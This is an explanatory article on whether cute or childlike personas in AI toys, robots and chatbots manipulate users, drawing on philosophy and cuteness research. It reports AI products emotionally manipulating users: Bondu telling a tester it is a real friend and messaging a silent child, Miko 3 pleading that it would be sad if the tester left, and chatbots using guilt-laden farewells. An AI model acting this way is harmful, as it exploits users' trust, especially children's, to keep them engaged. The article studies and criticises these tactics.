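# Cute and Childlike Design in AI Products as a Means of Manipulation

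## What is a cute or childlike persona, and when does it manipulate?

Designers make many robots, AI toys and chatbots seem young by giving them large eyes, small bodies, high voices or a child's way of talking. People tend to find these traits endearing. Makers present them as friendly, but critics suspect that they also get people to keep using a product, confide in it or spend money when they otherwise would not.

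Bondu, a plush dinosaur for children, is a good example of an AI toy, a physical toy that uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to hold open-ended conversations. Its maker, bondu, advertises games, stories, child-safe guardrails and parental controls. According to bondu's *FAQ*, the twelve-inch toy comes with a free month of a subscription that unlocks more conversation time, which families can then keep or cancel.

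The child-advocacy organisation Common Sense Media tested a plush alien called Grem, a small robot called Miko 3 and a toy called Bondu for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). When a tester told Bondu they were worried about using it too much, its answer included "I'm real as your friend". When a tester using an account with a stated age of six stopped replying, the toy sent several more messages. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) takes its title from how Jim Steyer, the organisation's chief executive, described such toys.

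Steyer's charge covers the soft body, the claim of friendship, the repeated messages and the subscription together. Any of these might keep a child talking to Bondu, or the child might simply like dinosaurs. A toy can influence a child without manipulating them, so the charge also depends on what counts as manipulation.

### Cuteness cues

A childlike persona is a character that speaks or behaves like a child or young animal, whatever the user's age. Designers build it from cuteness cues, which are features of look, voice, wording or movement that make a product seem young, small or endearing.

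The most familiar part of a cute persona is its *look*. In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz listed the infant features that people find cute, now known as the baby schema. An essay from NYU ITP, a New York University programme in interactive media, gives them as small size, roundness, a large forehead, bulging eyes, a small nose and mouth, stubby limbs and floppy movements. A robot with a big round head and big eyes has several of these features. *Dark Patterns of Cuteness* (2023), a chapter on children's learning apps, adds head tilting and a childlike *voice*, which can make even a faceless speaker seem young.

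*Wording* is the vocabulary and tone of the machine's output. One toy tested for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), was a plush rocket named Grok (not the chatbot). Its opening line introduced it as "your cheeky rocket buddy".

*Displayed need* is any sign that the machine is weak, upset or dependent on its user. When a PIRG tester asked Miko 3 for permission to go, the robot showed a scared expression, put its hands to its face and moved its body back and forth. Asked another time how it would feel if the tester left, it responded, "I would feel very sad if you went away". A robot's body can also display need. A 2017 article in The Conversation on home robots such as Jibo and Kuri points out that designers had left some without limbs, some without speech and some unable to move. The article interprets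 these limitations as deliberate signs of powerlessness. That may be right, though cost could also explain the missing arms.

Displayed need and cute wording are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Miko 3's sentence about sadness contains nothing childish, and a bank's chatbot could use it word for word. The sentence is an emotional appeal, a line or gesture in which a machine presents itself as sad, lonely, hurt or afraid and so presses the user to do something. A limbless robot displays need without making such an appeal.

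Cuteness also differs from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A kitten is cute without being humanlike, and according to the NYU essay, even the grille of a car can set off the same response. A navigation system with a calm adult voice is humanlike but not cute. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work in which humanlike agents increased disclosure, trust and compliance, but extending that finding to cuteness would require a separate test.

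A childlike product is not necessarily a product for children. *When it's Cute but also Dark* (Stockman, O'Connell and Nottingham, 2024), a study of the farming game FarmVille 3, observes that cute design has a proven appeal to adults as well. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, has a setting called Minor Mode, which would be pointless if only children used it. Conversely, a children's tutor could have the persona of a middle-aged teacher. Age labels do not establish who the users are either. Common Sense Media found cuddly toys labelled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged three to eight. In November 2026 campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing an age setting of 16 to 18 (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

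### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups.

One family of theories defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more usable version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A robot's large eyes could meet this definition even though they are in plain view, because only their effect has to be hidden. For example, the eyes would manipulate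 a man if they made him readier to tell the robot about his debts while he believed he was doing so because the robot gives good advice. The spoken line "please don't go" mostly would not count, because everyone notices it. Some philosophers reply that the intention can be the hidden part. This suits commercial products rather well, since a child who hears the line thinks a friend wants company and knows nothing about the subscription.

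An account of manipulation that covered every influence that gives no reasons would be too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview, which few would call manipulation, even though the applicant hopes to make an impression that the clothes do not justify. Giving a robot a round face may be no worse than dressing up for an interview.

Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not fit the situation. If a toy robot feels nothing, Miko 3's line about sadness invites both a false belief and misplaced guilt, since no one can wrong the robot. Cute looks are harder to judge because a robot's eyes are not a statement that can be false.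 A critic would have to argue that tenderness towards plastic is itself a mistaken emotion, and that argument would also apply to dolls and animated films. The trickery account also misses the case of an adult who knows the robot has no feelings but stays because its plea is awkward to refuse.

That adult is under pressure, and a third family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail are the standard cases. The target can see exactly what is going on, but refusing still has unpleasant consequences. Bondu's messages to a tester who had stopped replying look like nagging, and "please don't go" makes leaving feel unkind. A cute appearance alone doesn't press anyone to do anything, so on this view it cannot manipulate. It might still make refusing more unpleasant, if leaving something that resembles an infant feels worse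 than leaving a grey box. Only experiments can show whether it does.

Since each account misses clear cases, some philosophers combine them, so that fitting any one is enough. Joel Rudinow did this in 1978 with deception and pressure. Adding the bypassing of reason gives a workable definition: manipulation is influence that works by bypassing, misleading or improperly pressuring a person's judgement. This definition doesn't explain what the three have in common, and it depends heavily on what counts as improper pressure.

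Most definitions of manipulation require an intent to manipulate, which also makes them hard to apply to machines. When a language model generates a toy's replies, it may be that nobody wrote or approved a particular line. When a PIRG tester told Miko 3 that they wanted to play with friends, the robot started a nursery-rhyme video, and Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the maker had intended this to draw children back in. Michael Klenk's account handles such cases better than most. He argues that manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method gives those people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. By this account, a company that tunes a toy for longer conversations and never asks why they got longer could be manipulative, even if it never planned for the toy to plead with children.

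None of these accounts requires manipulation to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her. Similarly, a cute robot that pleads with a patient to take her pills might manipulate her for her own good.

The pill robot would not be a dark pattern, though, if the patient wants to stay on her medicine. A dark pattern is a design that leads users into choices they did not intend or that serve the company against their interests. The term comes from website and app design, where a standard example is the opt-out button that reads "No, I like paying full price". Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023), in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, argue that programmers could build such patterns into social robots by exploiting a person's one-sided bond with the machine. Dark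 patterns and manipulation overlap but are not the same. A company that lets customers delete their accounts only from a desktop browser has built a dark pattern, even if it has not fooled or shamed anybody. Stockman and colleagues go further and suggest that cuteness itself may be a dark pattern.

### One robot in four versions

A company could build a small desk robot in four versions, each combining one of two bodies with one of two responses to a goodbye. The plain body is a grey box with a neutral voice, while the cute one has a rounded head, large eyes and a high voice. When the user says goodbye, the robot either stays silent or plays the line "please don't go".

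Now suppose that an experimenter builds only two of these robots, a plain one that stays silent and a cute one that pleads. After saying goodbye, people stay for two minutes with the plain robot and ten minutes with the cute one. At least four explanations fit the eight extra minutes, so the experimenter can't conclude that cuteness made people stay. The explanations are shown here with invented figures for the average number of minutes that people stay.

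| What is really at work | Plain, silent | Plain, with the line | Cute, silent | Cute, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the line | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Only the cute body | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Each adds its share | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Neither works without the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The outer columns are identical in every row, so an experimenter who has only those two robots can't distinguish the explanations, even with more participants. The explanations differ in the middle columns. In the bottom row, the effect of the line depends on the body, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the line's effect in the cute body (10 − 2 = 8) minus its effect in the plain body (2 − 2 = 0), which is 8. In the row where each feature adds its share, the line adds four minutes in either body, so the interaction is zero.

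If the company removed the line but kept the cute body, the eight extra minutes would disappear in the first and last rows, stay at eight in the second, and fall to four in the third.

Real evidence seldom fills all four columns. De Freitas and colleagues experimented with the farewell messages of companion chatbots, AI systems that converse in a humanlike way and keep up a relationship over many sessions. They found that manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence that the wording matters, but it doesn't show whether a cute body would add to the effect. The toy tests by PIRG and Common Sense Media can't separate the effect of the words from that of the body either, because every product they examined was a toy.

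### Four levels of evidence

How long someone stays in the chair is only one possible outcome. The weakest evidence is a *rating* of the desk robot as cute, trustworthy or manipulative. A *stated intention* to stay, buy the robot or stop using it is a little stronger. An *observed act*, such as staying, paying or handing over a phone number, is stronger still. The strongest evidence is an *act against the person's own interest*, such as staying up with the robot until two in the morning before an exam.

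Results at different levels can conflict. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the farewell tactics that kept people chatting also raised their ratings of manipulation and their stated intention to quit the app. The tactics may prolong a chat but drive customers away later, and a researcher with only the chat logs or only the stated intentions would see just one side of this.

The toy tests do not reach even the lowest level, because researchers using children's accounts did the testing and recorded what the toys produced. Their transcripts show that Miko 3 can output a plea, but not how a five-year-old reacts to it. When Common Sense Media writes that these toys create real attachment in children, it is inferring this from the design.

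Only the fourth level comes close to showing harmful manipulation, and it is the hardest to reach. Staying after a goodbye is a step towards it, because the person had said they wanted to leave, but people change their minds, and a few more messages do little harm. An investigator needs independent evidence of what was in the person's interest, such as a time limit set beforehand, regret the next day, or a measurable loss of money or sleep. For small children, the investigator has to rely on a parent's judgement instead, which is less reliable. Even a clear loss is not enough, since people also lose sleep by staying up to read a good novel. The cute or pleading version has to cause more of the loss than the other versions, and do so by bypassing, misleading or improperly pressuring the person's judgement.

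## Why do baby-like features make people want to care?

An instinct to care for infants is the usual explanation for why a round head and large eyes might keep someone beside a desk robot. Lorenz proposed this instinct in a 1943 article. Ethologists of his day thought that certain stimuli triggered fixed patterns of behaviour in animals through "innate releasing mechanisms", and he suggested that people have one for small children. He thought infant features produce a distinctive tender feeling and an urge to act as a parent would, and that dolls and animals with the same features could have this effect too.

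*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates Lorenz's list of baby-like features from the German. The list includes the familiar large head and eyes, domed forehead, short limbs and rounded body, but also large hands and feet, chubby cheeks and a soft, elastic surface. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Most modern versions include a small nose and mouth, which appear in his drawings but not in his list. Later researchers have mostly studied faces, so they know much less about the soft surface and the clumsiness, which matter at least as much as the face in a plush toy.

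Lorenz compiled his list of baby-like features by introspection, as Nittono (2013) points out in *かわいさと幼さ* ("Cuteness and Infantility"), and measured no infants. His drawing sets a child, a jerboa, a Pekingese and a robin beside a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole. All the animals in it are adults, so it contrasts cute with less cute rather than young with old. He also wrote that young rhesus monkeys and baboons do not seem cute, because their cheeks are hollow.

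### Altered photographs of infants

Early experiments used line drawings. Studies that used real photographs compared different babies, who also differ in hair, eye colour and symmetry. Glocker, Langleben and colleagues avoided these differences in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009) by making several versions of the same infant's face.

The team first measured 40 photographs of infants aged 7 to 13 months. They recorded the width of the face and five proportions: the height of the forehead, the width of the eyes, the length and width of the nose, and the width of the mouth. They then used morphing software to make two new versions of each of 17 photographs. The "high" version had a wider face, a taller forehead, larger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and the "low" version had the reverse. To keep the faces natural, they kept every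 feature within two standard deviations of the average for the 40 infants. For example, each eye took up 18.5% of the face's width on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so an altered eye could take up between 16.7% and 20.3%.

A face's baby-schema score was the average of six numbers, each giving how many standard deviations one feature was above or below average. A smaller-than-average nose or mouth counted as positive. The high versions averaged 1.0, the originals 0 and the low versions −1.1.

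Students then rated all 51 faces, each shown for four seconds. After exclusions, 62 students rated cuteness on a five-point scale, and another 44 rated how much they would like to take care of the infant. Both ratings rose from the low version to the original, and from the original to the high version. Since little besides the proportions changed, this is good evidence that the proportions caused the difference. However, the experimenters had told the students that each infant would appear in several versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. The students also only stated a wish to care for the infants and did not have to act on it.

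The same team showed the same faces to 16 childless women aged 20 to 28 (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*). The women rated cuteness while a brain scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect measure of brain activity. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region linked to the anticipation of reward, increased with the baby-schema score. The team took this to be the mechanism by which cute features motivate care.

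The scans do not fully support that reading. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, which other researchers have linked to cooperation and giving to charity, so its activity could reflect a wish to hold the baby, play with it, or keep looking at it. Two later studies of mothers, by another group, found no difference in brain response between more and less babyish faces. One of them, *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces*, does not refute the earlier result because it recorded electrical signals from the scalp, a method that may miss activity so deep in the brain. The mothers' ratings of cuteness and their willingness to care did rise with the baby schema.

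### Care or company?

In 2011, Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt argued instead that cuteness makes people want to engage socially with cute things, for instance by playing with them or talking to them, and that care sometimes follows. As Nittono summarises the theory, people who find something cute see social value in it and become more likely to think it has a mind. Sherman and Haidt treat disgust as the opposite response because it makes people more likely to treat someone as if they had no mind.

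Adults rate babies of nine to eleven months as cuter than newborns, and full-term babies as cuter than premature ones, which suggests that cuteness does not signal need. Sherman and Haidt cite the low ratings of newborns as evidence for their view, along with the finding that smiling children seem cuter than blank-faced ones. A defender of Lorenz could reply that cuteness may guide care without tracking need, if parents with little to spare did best by investing in infants who were likely to live. Kawaguchi and Waller cite an estimate that about a quarter of infants in past centuries died before their first birthday, and adults judge cuter infants to be healthier.

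Glocker's experiments cannot settle this, because her team asked about the wish to care but not the wish to play. Nittono and Ihara had 180 students think of cute things in four categories: babies and small animals, other people, objects such as flowers or cakes, and idiosyncratic choices such as lizards or mushrooms. The students rated how cute each was, how much they wanted to be near it, and how much they wanted to help or protect it. With the other answers held constant, cuteness was associated with the wish to be near but not with the wish to protect, even for babies and small animals. The answers were strongly correlated, which makes them hard to separate, but the result favours Sherman and Haidt's view.

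The two theories predict different responses to cute machines. A parental instinct would make people protect a cute robot from harm, whereas a social instinct would make them talk to it and assume it has feelings. Sherman and Haidt cite evidence that people who have just seen pictures of baby animals are more likely to name a robot vacuum cleaner or talk to it than people who have seen adult animals. The social theory seems more useful for understanding chatbots, which have no body to protect.

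### Do cute pictures make people more careful?

Both theories rest mostly on what people say they feel. A separate group of experiments measured what people do after looking at something cute.

*Viewing Cute Images Increases Behavioral Carefulness* (Sherman, Haidt and Coan, 2009) used the children's game Operation, in which players use tweezers to take small plastic parts out of a patient's body without touching the edges of the holes. Participants played once, looked at pictures of either puppies and kittens or grown dogs and cats, and played again. Those who had seen the baby animals improved more. The first experiment had 40 women, according to Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about the research. The second included men and used pictures better matched for interest. Scientific American reported that the baby animals again improved people's scores but not their grip strength, so the pictures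 had probably not just made them try harder. Sherman and colleagues concluded that tenderness makes people physically gentler, which would help anyone handling a delicate child.

In *The Power of Kawaii* (2012), Nittono, Fukushima and colleagues repeated the test with 48 students in Hiroshima, using a Japanese version of the game. Scores rose by an average of 44% among students who saw puppies and kittens, compared with 12% among those who saw adult animals. The first group also took 12% longer to play the game, while the second barely slowed down.

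In a second experiment, another 48 students had three minutes to count how often a given digit appeared in each of a series of number grids. Correct answers rose by 16% after pictures of baby animals, but by only about 1% after pictures of adult animals or appetising food. This task did not involve using tweezers or helping a patient, and this time the students worked faster. Nittono and colleagues therefore doubted that slower movement or a wish to help could explain both results, and suggested that cute pictures narrow attention. They tested this by showing 36 students large letters made up of small ones. People usually recognise the large letter faster, and this advantage seemed to shrink after the pictures of baby animals. The evidence was weak, because the main test missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07) and only a more specific comparison passed it (p = 0.02).

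Later attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. Yoshikawa, Nittono and Masaki (2020), in *Effects of Viewing Cute Pictures on Quiet Eye Duration*, found it again in a fine motor task with 28 students, and *The Effects of Viewing Cute Pictures on Performance* extended it to basketball free throws. Ziv and Fox (2022), in *Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks*, ran a larger, preregistered online test in which 98 participants did two tasks that demand attention. In one, they responded to the word "left" or "right" while ignoring which side of the screen it was on. In the other, they switched between judging the colour and the shape of a figure. Everyone improved with practice, but viewing pictures of puppies and kittens made no difference.

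The study may have found no effect because participants rated the baby animals only slightly cuter than the adults (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). An exploratory analysis also suggested that pet owners might respond differently. Fox and Ziv (2022), in *The effects of viewing cute images*, tested both possibilities with 164 people and pictures that differed much more in cuteness (4.2 against 2.7). The puppies again had no effect, whether or not participants owned dogs.

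Neither of these studies used a task with tweezers, so cute pictures may still steady people's hands. But the broader claim that they sharpen attention now looks weak. Nittono and colleagues had suggested using cute objects to make drivers and office workers more careful, and the later results give little reason to expect this to work.

Nittono and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues had people recall or read about one of six positive emotions and then judge a persuasive message. Enthusiasm and amusement made weak arguments more convincing, but nurturant love, the tender concern that people feel for a small child, made them less convincing. Tenderness may therefore make people more wary in some situations, though the participants' feelings did not come from seeing the speaker's face.

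### Animals and cars

People respond to infant features in animals as well as in humans. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, altered photographs of people, dogs and cats, and found that children aged three to six looked longer at the more babyish version in each species. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* found that people who have just looked at very cute babies find the next baby less cute, and that looking at very cute puppies shifts their judgement of human babies in the same way. This after-effect suggests that a single mental process handles both.

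That process seems to use a human template. In Borgi's photographs, kittens had slightly narrower eyes relative to their faces than adult cats did, and puppies and adult dogs did not differ on this measure. So an illustrator who gives a kitten enormous eyes makes it look less like a real kitten and more like a human baby.

In *Isn't It Cute* (2011), Miesler, Leder and Herrmann tried the same thing with cars. A graphic designer took frontal pictures of 16 models, enlarged the headlights by 20%, shrank the middle grille by 20%, and made the air intake narrower and taller. The researchers recruited 57 students and analysed data from 49, of whom 28 saw cars and 21 saw human faces with similar but smaller changes. Skin electrodes, which can detect smiles too faint to see, recorded activity in the muscles that raise the corners of the mouth and furrow the brow.

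The babyish cars activated people's smiling muscle more than the originals did, and the difference appeared within the first second. The frowning muscle showed no effect. Cuteness ratings rose only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Miesler and colleagues take the speed of the response as a sign that it is innate, and say it stayed stable when people saw the cars again.

Their data do not fully fit an automatic reflex. On the second viewing, the response to the babyish cars persisted, but the response to the ordinary cars rose until the difference between them was no longer significant. The students had also seen every picture earlier in the session, when they were rating attractiveness, and the altered headlights then had no detectable effect on either muscle. An automatic reflex should not depend on what people have been asked to judge. The experiment shows that a few changes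 to a car's appearance can produce a faint smile in someone who is thinking about cuteness. It did not test whether anyone would look after the car or pay more for it.

### Kawaii without the baby

Some things seem cute without looking young. The Japanese word *kawaii*, which English speakers usually translate as "cute", comes from an expression for a flushed face. It once conveyed shame or pity and later came to mean being unable to leave someone alone. Today people apply it to flowers, accessories and cakes.

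Nittono and Ihara gave 166 students a list of 93 things that people might call kawaii. Half the students rated how cute each item was and the other half rated how infantile it was, so that nobody would feel obliged to make the two ratings match. The ratings were moderately correlated (0.50), and babies and children scored high on both. But 34 items, including smiles and women, scored high on cuteness and low on infantility. Male and female students both rated a smile as the cutest item, while babies ranked second among the men and fourth among the women.

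Adults find only some childish behaviour cute. Nittono describes research by David Bjorklund and colleagues on how adults react to children's mistakes. Adults warmed to a child who said the sun had not come out because it was angry, but reacted badly to one who boasted of being able to memorise twenty pictures in a minute. A toy with a childlike persona may likewise charm people when it makes up stories about the moon but annoy them when it overestimates its abilities.

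An object may also look slightly cuter when someone is holding it. Ohashi and Nittono (2026), in *Beyond the baby schema*, showed photographs of a soft toy or a plain cylindrical pillow to 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States. A person held the object in half of the photographs, and it lay untouched in the other half. People in both countries found the soft toys, a panda and a triceratops, far cuter than the pillows. Touch made objects seem a little cuter in the combined data, though not reliably in Japan alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.80 for the kind of object and 0.02 for touch. The first figure is high partly because the toys had faces and the pillows did not, so it doesn't measure the effect of babyish features alone. The touch result suggests that an advertisement showing a child hugging a robot may make the robot look slightly cuter than a picture of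 it alone would.

### Is the response innate?

Lorenz thought the response was innate, partly because he believed that children show it from the age of about one. Borgi's results with three-year-olds fit his view, but children that age have already spent years among soft toys and cartoons, so they may have learned the response. Studies of younger and older children conflict. In one that Kawaguchi and Waller review, babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant ones. Another found that children aged seven to ten preferred infants, and a third found no such preference until the age of 13 or 14 in girls and about two years later in boys.

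If the response to baby-like features comes from an old instinct for parental care, related species should show it too. Some monkeys do look longer at infants of their own species than at adults. But Kawaguchi and Waller found no study that tested whether the features people find cute affect other primates, and chimpanzees seem to judge age more by the colour of a face than by its shape. A strong response to the baby schema may be unique to humans, whose children need care for an unusually long time.

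Differences between the sexes depend on what researchers measure. In the first of Glocker's experiments, men and women agreed about which infants were cute. Compared with the original faces, both sexes were less motivated to care for infants whose faces had been made less baby-like, but only women were more motivated to care for those made more baby-like. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the sexes differ in motivation, not perception. *Female and male responses to cuteness, age and emotion in infant faces* (2010) does report a difference in perception, finding that women and men differ in how well they can tell cuter infants from less cute ones. In two of Nittono's three picture experiments, women rated all the pictures, including those of food, as cuter than men did. The pictures nevertheless affected the performance of both sexes alike.

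Ohashi and Nittono found no overall difference between Japanese and American ratings of how cute the objects were, so culture may have little effect on these judgments. But both countries are rich and share many of the same cartoons, which makes this a weak test of universality. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their brain scans whether the response is evolved or partly shaped by toys and films.

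How strongly people respond to baby-like features matters more for judging a product than whether the response is instinctive or learned. A company could exploit a learned habit as easily as an instinct, although people might find the habit easier to unlearn.

### From a rating to real care

Rating a baby's photograph highly is very different from caring for the baby, and the studies that come closest to measuring actual care are correlational. Kawaguchi and Waller cite research in which mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive infants tended towards routine caregiving. This pattern fits Sherman and Haidt's account better than Lorenz's, because the less attractive infants still received care. In another study, premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive did better in hospital. The nurses may have given them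 more attention, or the healthier babies may have looked more attractive from the start.

Shelter dogs that more often make "puppy dog eyes", a facial expression that people find infantile, find new homes sooner. Adopting a dog means years of feeding and walking it, so this is much stronger evidence than a rating. But it is a correlation, and dogs that make the expression more often may also be friendlier or spend more time looking at visitors.

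## How do designers make robots and chatbots seem young?

A designer can decide exactly when a robot will look sad. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made many of these decisions in the late 1990s when she built Kismet, a robot head that she wanted people to treat as a baby. In her papers, she explains what each feature was for, which few companies do for their products.

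### Kismet's face and drives

The robot Kismet mostly babbled, and it was a bare head on a platform, about one and a half times the size of an adult's. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes its folded paper ears, red rubber tubing lips and heavily lidded doll's eyes with false lashes. Breazeal used features from the baby schema, such as large eyes, but made the robot look like an imaginary young animal because she thought an imperfect copy of a human would disturb people.

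Three programs that Breazeal called drives governed the robot's expressions. One concerned people, another toys and other moving things, and the third rest. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe each drive as a number between −2,000 (far too much stimulation) and 2,000 (far too little), with a comfortable range in the middle. The number for people rose slowly when the cameras detected no face and fell when they detected one. If the face moved too much or came too close, the number dropped below the comfortable range.

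Kismet's "emotions" were programs too. Each one multiplied its inputs, such as the level of a drive, by fixed weights, added the results to a constant, and became active when the total passed a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sadness program's only input was the drive for people, with a weight of 0.5, a constant of 100 and a threshold of 600. Kismet would begin to look sad once the drive passed 1,000, and sadder as it rose further.

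Breazeal and Scassellati recorded the numbers while an experimenter interacted with the robot in different ways.

| What the experimenter did | State of the drive | Kismet's expression |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of view | Too little company | Sadness |
| Faced the robot, moving gently | Comfortable | Interest and happiness |
| Swayed back and forth in front of it | Too much company | Disgust, later mixed with anger |
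| Waved a hand gently | Comfortable | Interest |
| Waved in large sweeps | Too much stimulation | Fear |

If the excess continued until a drive reached its limit, Kismet "fell asleep", which shut out the world and reset all the drives.

These expressions can lead a stranger to act as a caregiver. A person who sees the sad face and comes closer gives the cameras a face to detect, so the drive falls and the robot begins to look happy. A person who is too boisterous sees fear or disgust and eases off. Either way, the person keeps Kismet's numbers in the comfortable range without knowing they exist. Some cues also solved engineering problems. When an object was too close for the cameras to see well, Kismet backed away, which helped a little. According to MIT News, Breazeal expected a larger benefit from people taking the movement as a hint to back away too.

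Kismet's apparent happiness had little to do with company in the ordinary sense. Its software counted a plush toy cow's face as a face, so the robot looked happy when the experimenter showed it the cow's face and sad when she showed it the cow's backside.

Breazeal and Scassellati wrote that they wanted a robot that "learns how to manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives", as a baby learns to do by crying. Kismet could not yet learn this, but its sad face was already an emotional appeal, like Miko 3's line about feeling sad. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) states that she intended the sorrowful expression to draw people's attention. To test whether people could read Kismet's expressions, she had seventeen people, most of them 12-year-olds, choose among ten labels for pictures of its face. They recognised sorrow 83% of the time and fear 47% of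 the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

### What visitors did

*Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 2002) describes recorded sessions in which five women aged 23 to 54 praised, scolded and soothed the robot Kismet and tried to get its attention. Four of them did not know the robot well. When Kismet's software classified a woman's tone of voice as scolding, the robot lowered its head and looked sad. Several women then stopped at once, turned to the experimenter with an anguished look and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". One apologised to the robot.

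Not all the women reacted this way. One kept scolding in a lower and lower voice until Kismet frowned, as instructed. The experimenter had asked the women to continue until they felt the robot had understood. The guilt is more striking given that instruction, because the women knew the scolding was an exercise.

In the summer of 2001, Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children, mostly aged 8 to 13, to Kismet or Cog, a humanoid robot with arms and an upper body. Each child had about 20 minutes alone with a robot. Many of the children, especially girls, acted like Kismet's parents. A ten-year-old sang it the alphabet and played peekaboo with it. A five-year-old first retreated into a corner, but later stroked its face, told it "Don't be scared" and hugged it. A nine-year-old concluded that Kismet was a little older than her six-week-old sister because it spoke better.

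Most children treated Cog as a playmate instead. Kismet's baby-like face could explain the difference, but the robots also differed in many other ways. Kismet babbled and made faces, while Cog copied arm movements, which is easy to turn into a game. Turkle and colleagues call their study exploratory and do not present it as an experiment.

Both robots often malfunctioned, and the children made excuses for them. When Kismet failed to answer or only babbled, the ten-year-old apologised for not hearing it and patiently asked again. Because babies often fail to answer questions, silence seems less like a fault in a babylike robot than it would in a robot butler.

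### Why build an infant?

Breazeal wanted Kismet to eventually learn from people, as a child does. But Time's *The Machine Nurturer* points out that people spend a great deal of time talking to the young and looking after them, and give robots much less of this attention. A robot that people wanted to look after might get more.

A robot that seems young might also get lessons it can follow. Parents simplify tasks for small children, remove distractions, repeat themselves and exaggerate their intonation. Kismet's software relied on that exaggerated intonation. It sorted speech by pitch and energy, without needing to understand the words, into praise, scolding, soothing, calls for attention and neutral speech. Breazeal built it around patterns that psychologists had found in mothers' speech to infants, such as the long rise and fall of "good bo-o-y". A flat tone would have given it much less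 information. On 371 new recordings of women's voices, it chose the right category 82% of the time, recognising 97.5% of the scoldings but only 76% of the praise.

Conversation posed a similar problem. Adults typically start speaking about a quarter of a second after the other person stops, but Kismet needed at least half a second. Breazeal told four newcomers aged 12 to 28 that the robot only babbled and did not understand English, then asked them to have a "play" conversation with it. At first they spoke in long phrases and Kismet interrupted them. They then tended to use shorter phrases, wait longer and watch for the raised eyebrows or forward lean that signalled their turn. One person's first stretch of smooth turn-taking lasted 13 seconds, and a later one lasted more than a minute. Across all four, about 82% of turns went smoothly.

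These sessions show that people adapt to a robot's cues, but not that the baby-like face is the reason, because Breazeal did not test the same software with an adult or plain face. People also slow down for an automated phone line that keeps mishearing them. However, Brian Scassellati, who worked on both Kismet and Cog and later founded a robotics laboratory at Yale, says in The Next Web's *Why being cute improves a robot’s functions* (2018) that people speak more slowly and clearly to cute robots, which makes their speech easier to process.

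### Dependence as a design method

Kismet never went on sale, but toys that needed care were already popular. The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese company Bandai introduced in 1996, was a virtual creature on a small screen in a plastic egg. Under its instructions, children had to fill rows of hearts for hunger and happiness by feeding and playing with it. Turkle and colleagues report that a neglected Tamagotchi in Japan died, and that some versions let the owner send it to a virtual graveyard. The American version became an angel and returned to its home planet, and the child could then press a reset button to start again. On its website, Bandai asked children what kind of "virtual caretaker" they would be.

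The Tamagotchi used very little of the baby schema to get children to care for it. The creature was a few dots on a screen, and children kept coming back because it had needs on a schedule and there was a penalty for missing them. A child who wanted to stop could see what would happen to the pet, so the design is close to the guilt trips that some philosophers consider manipulation. The American version had a reset button, which made quitting less unpleasant.

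Furby, a furry toy with large eyes that became a fad in 1998 and 1999, was designed to seem as if it needed teaching. It began by speaking an invented language called Furbish and gradually switched to English phrases. The switch followed a fixed program and would have happened even with a child who spoke only Portuguese, but most children aged five to nine believed they had taught the toy English. This false belief probably strengthened their bond with it, since Turkle and colleagues found that children who thought they had taught the robot Kismet something also felt closer to it.

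In a lecture reported by Medical Xpress (2006), the psychologist Sherry Turkle suggested that "nurturing" might be the use that makes such machines succeed. People would take care of the computer rather than the other way around.

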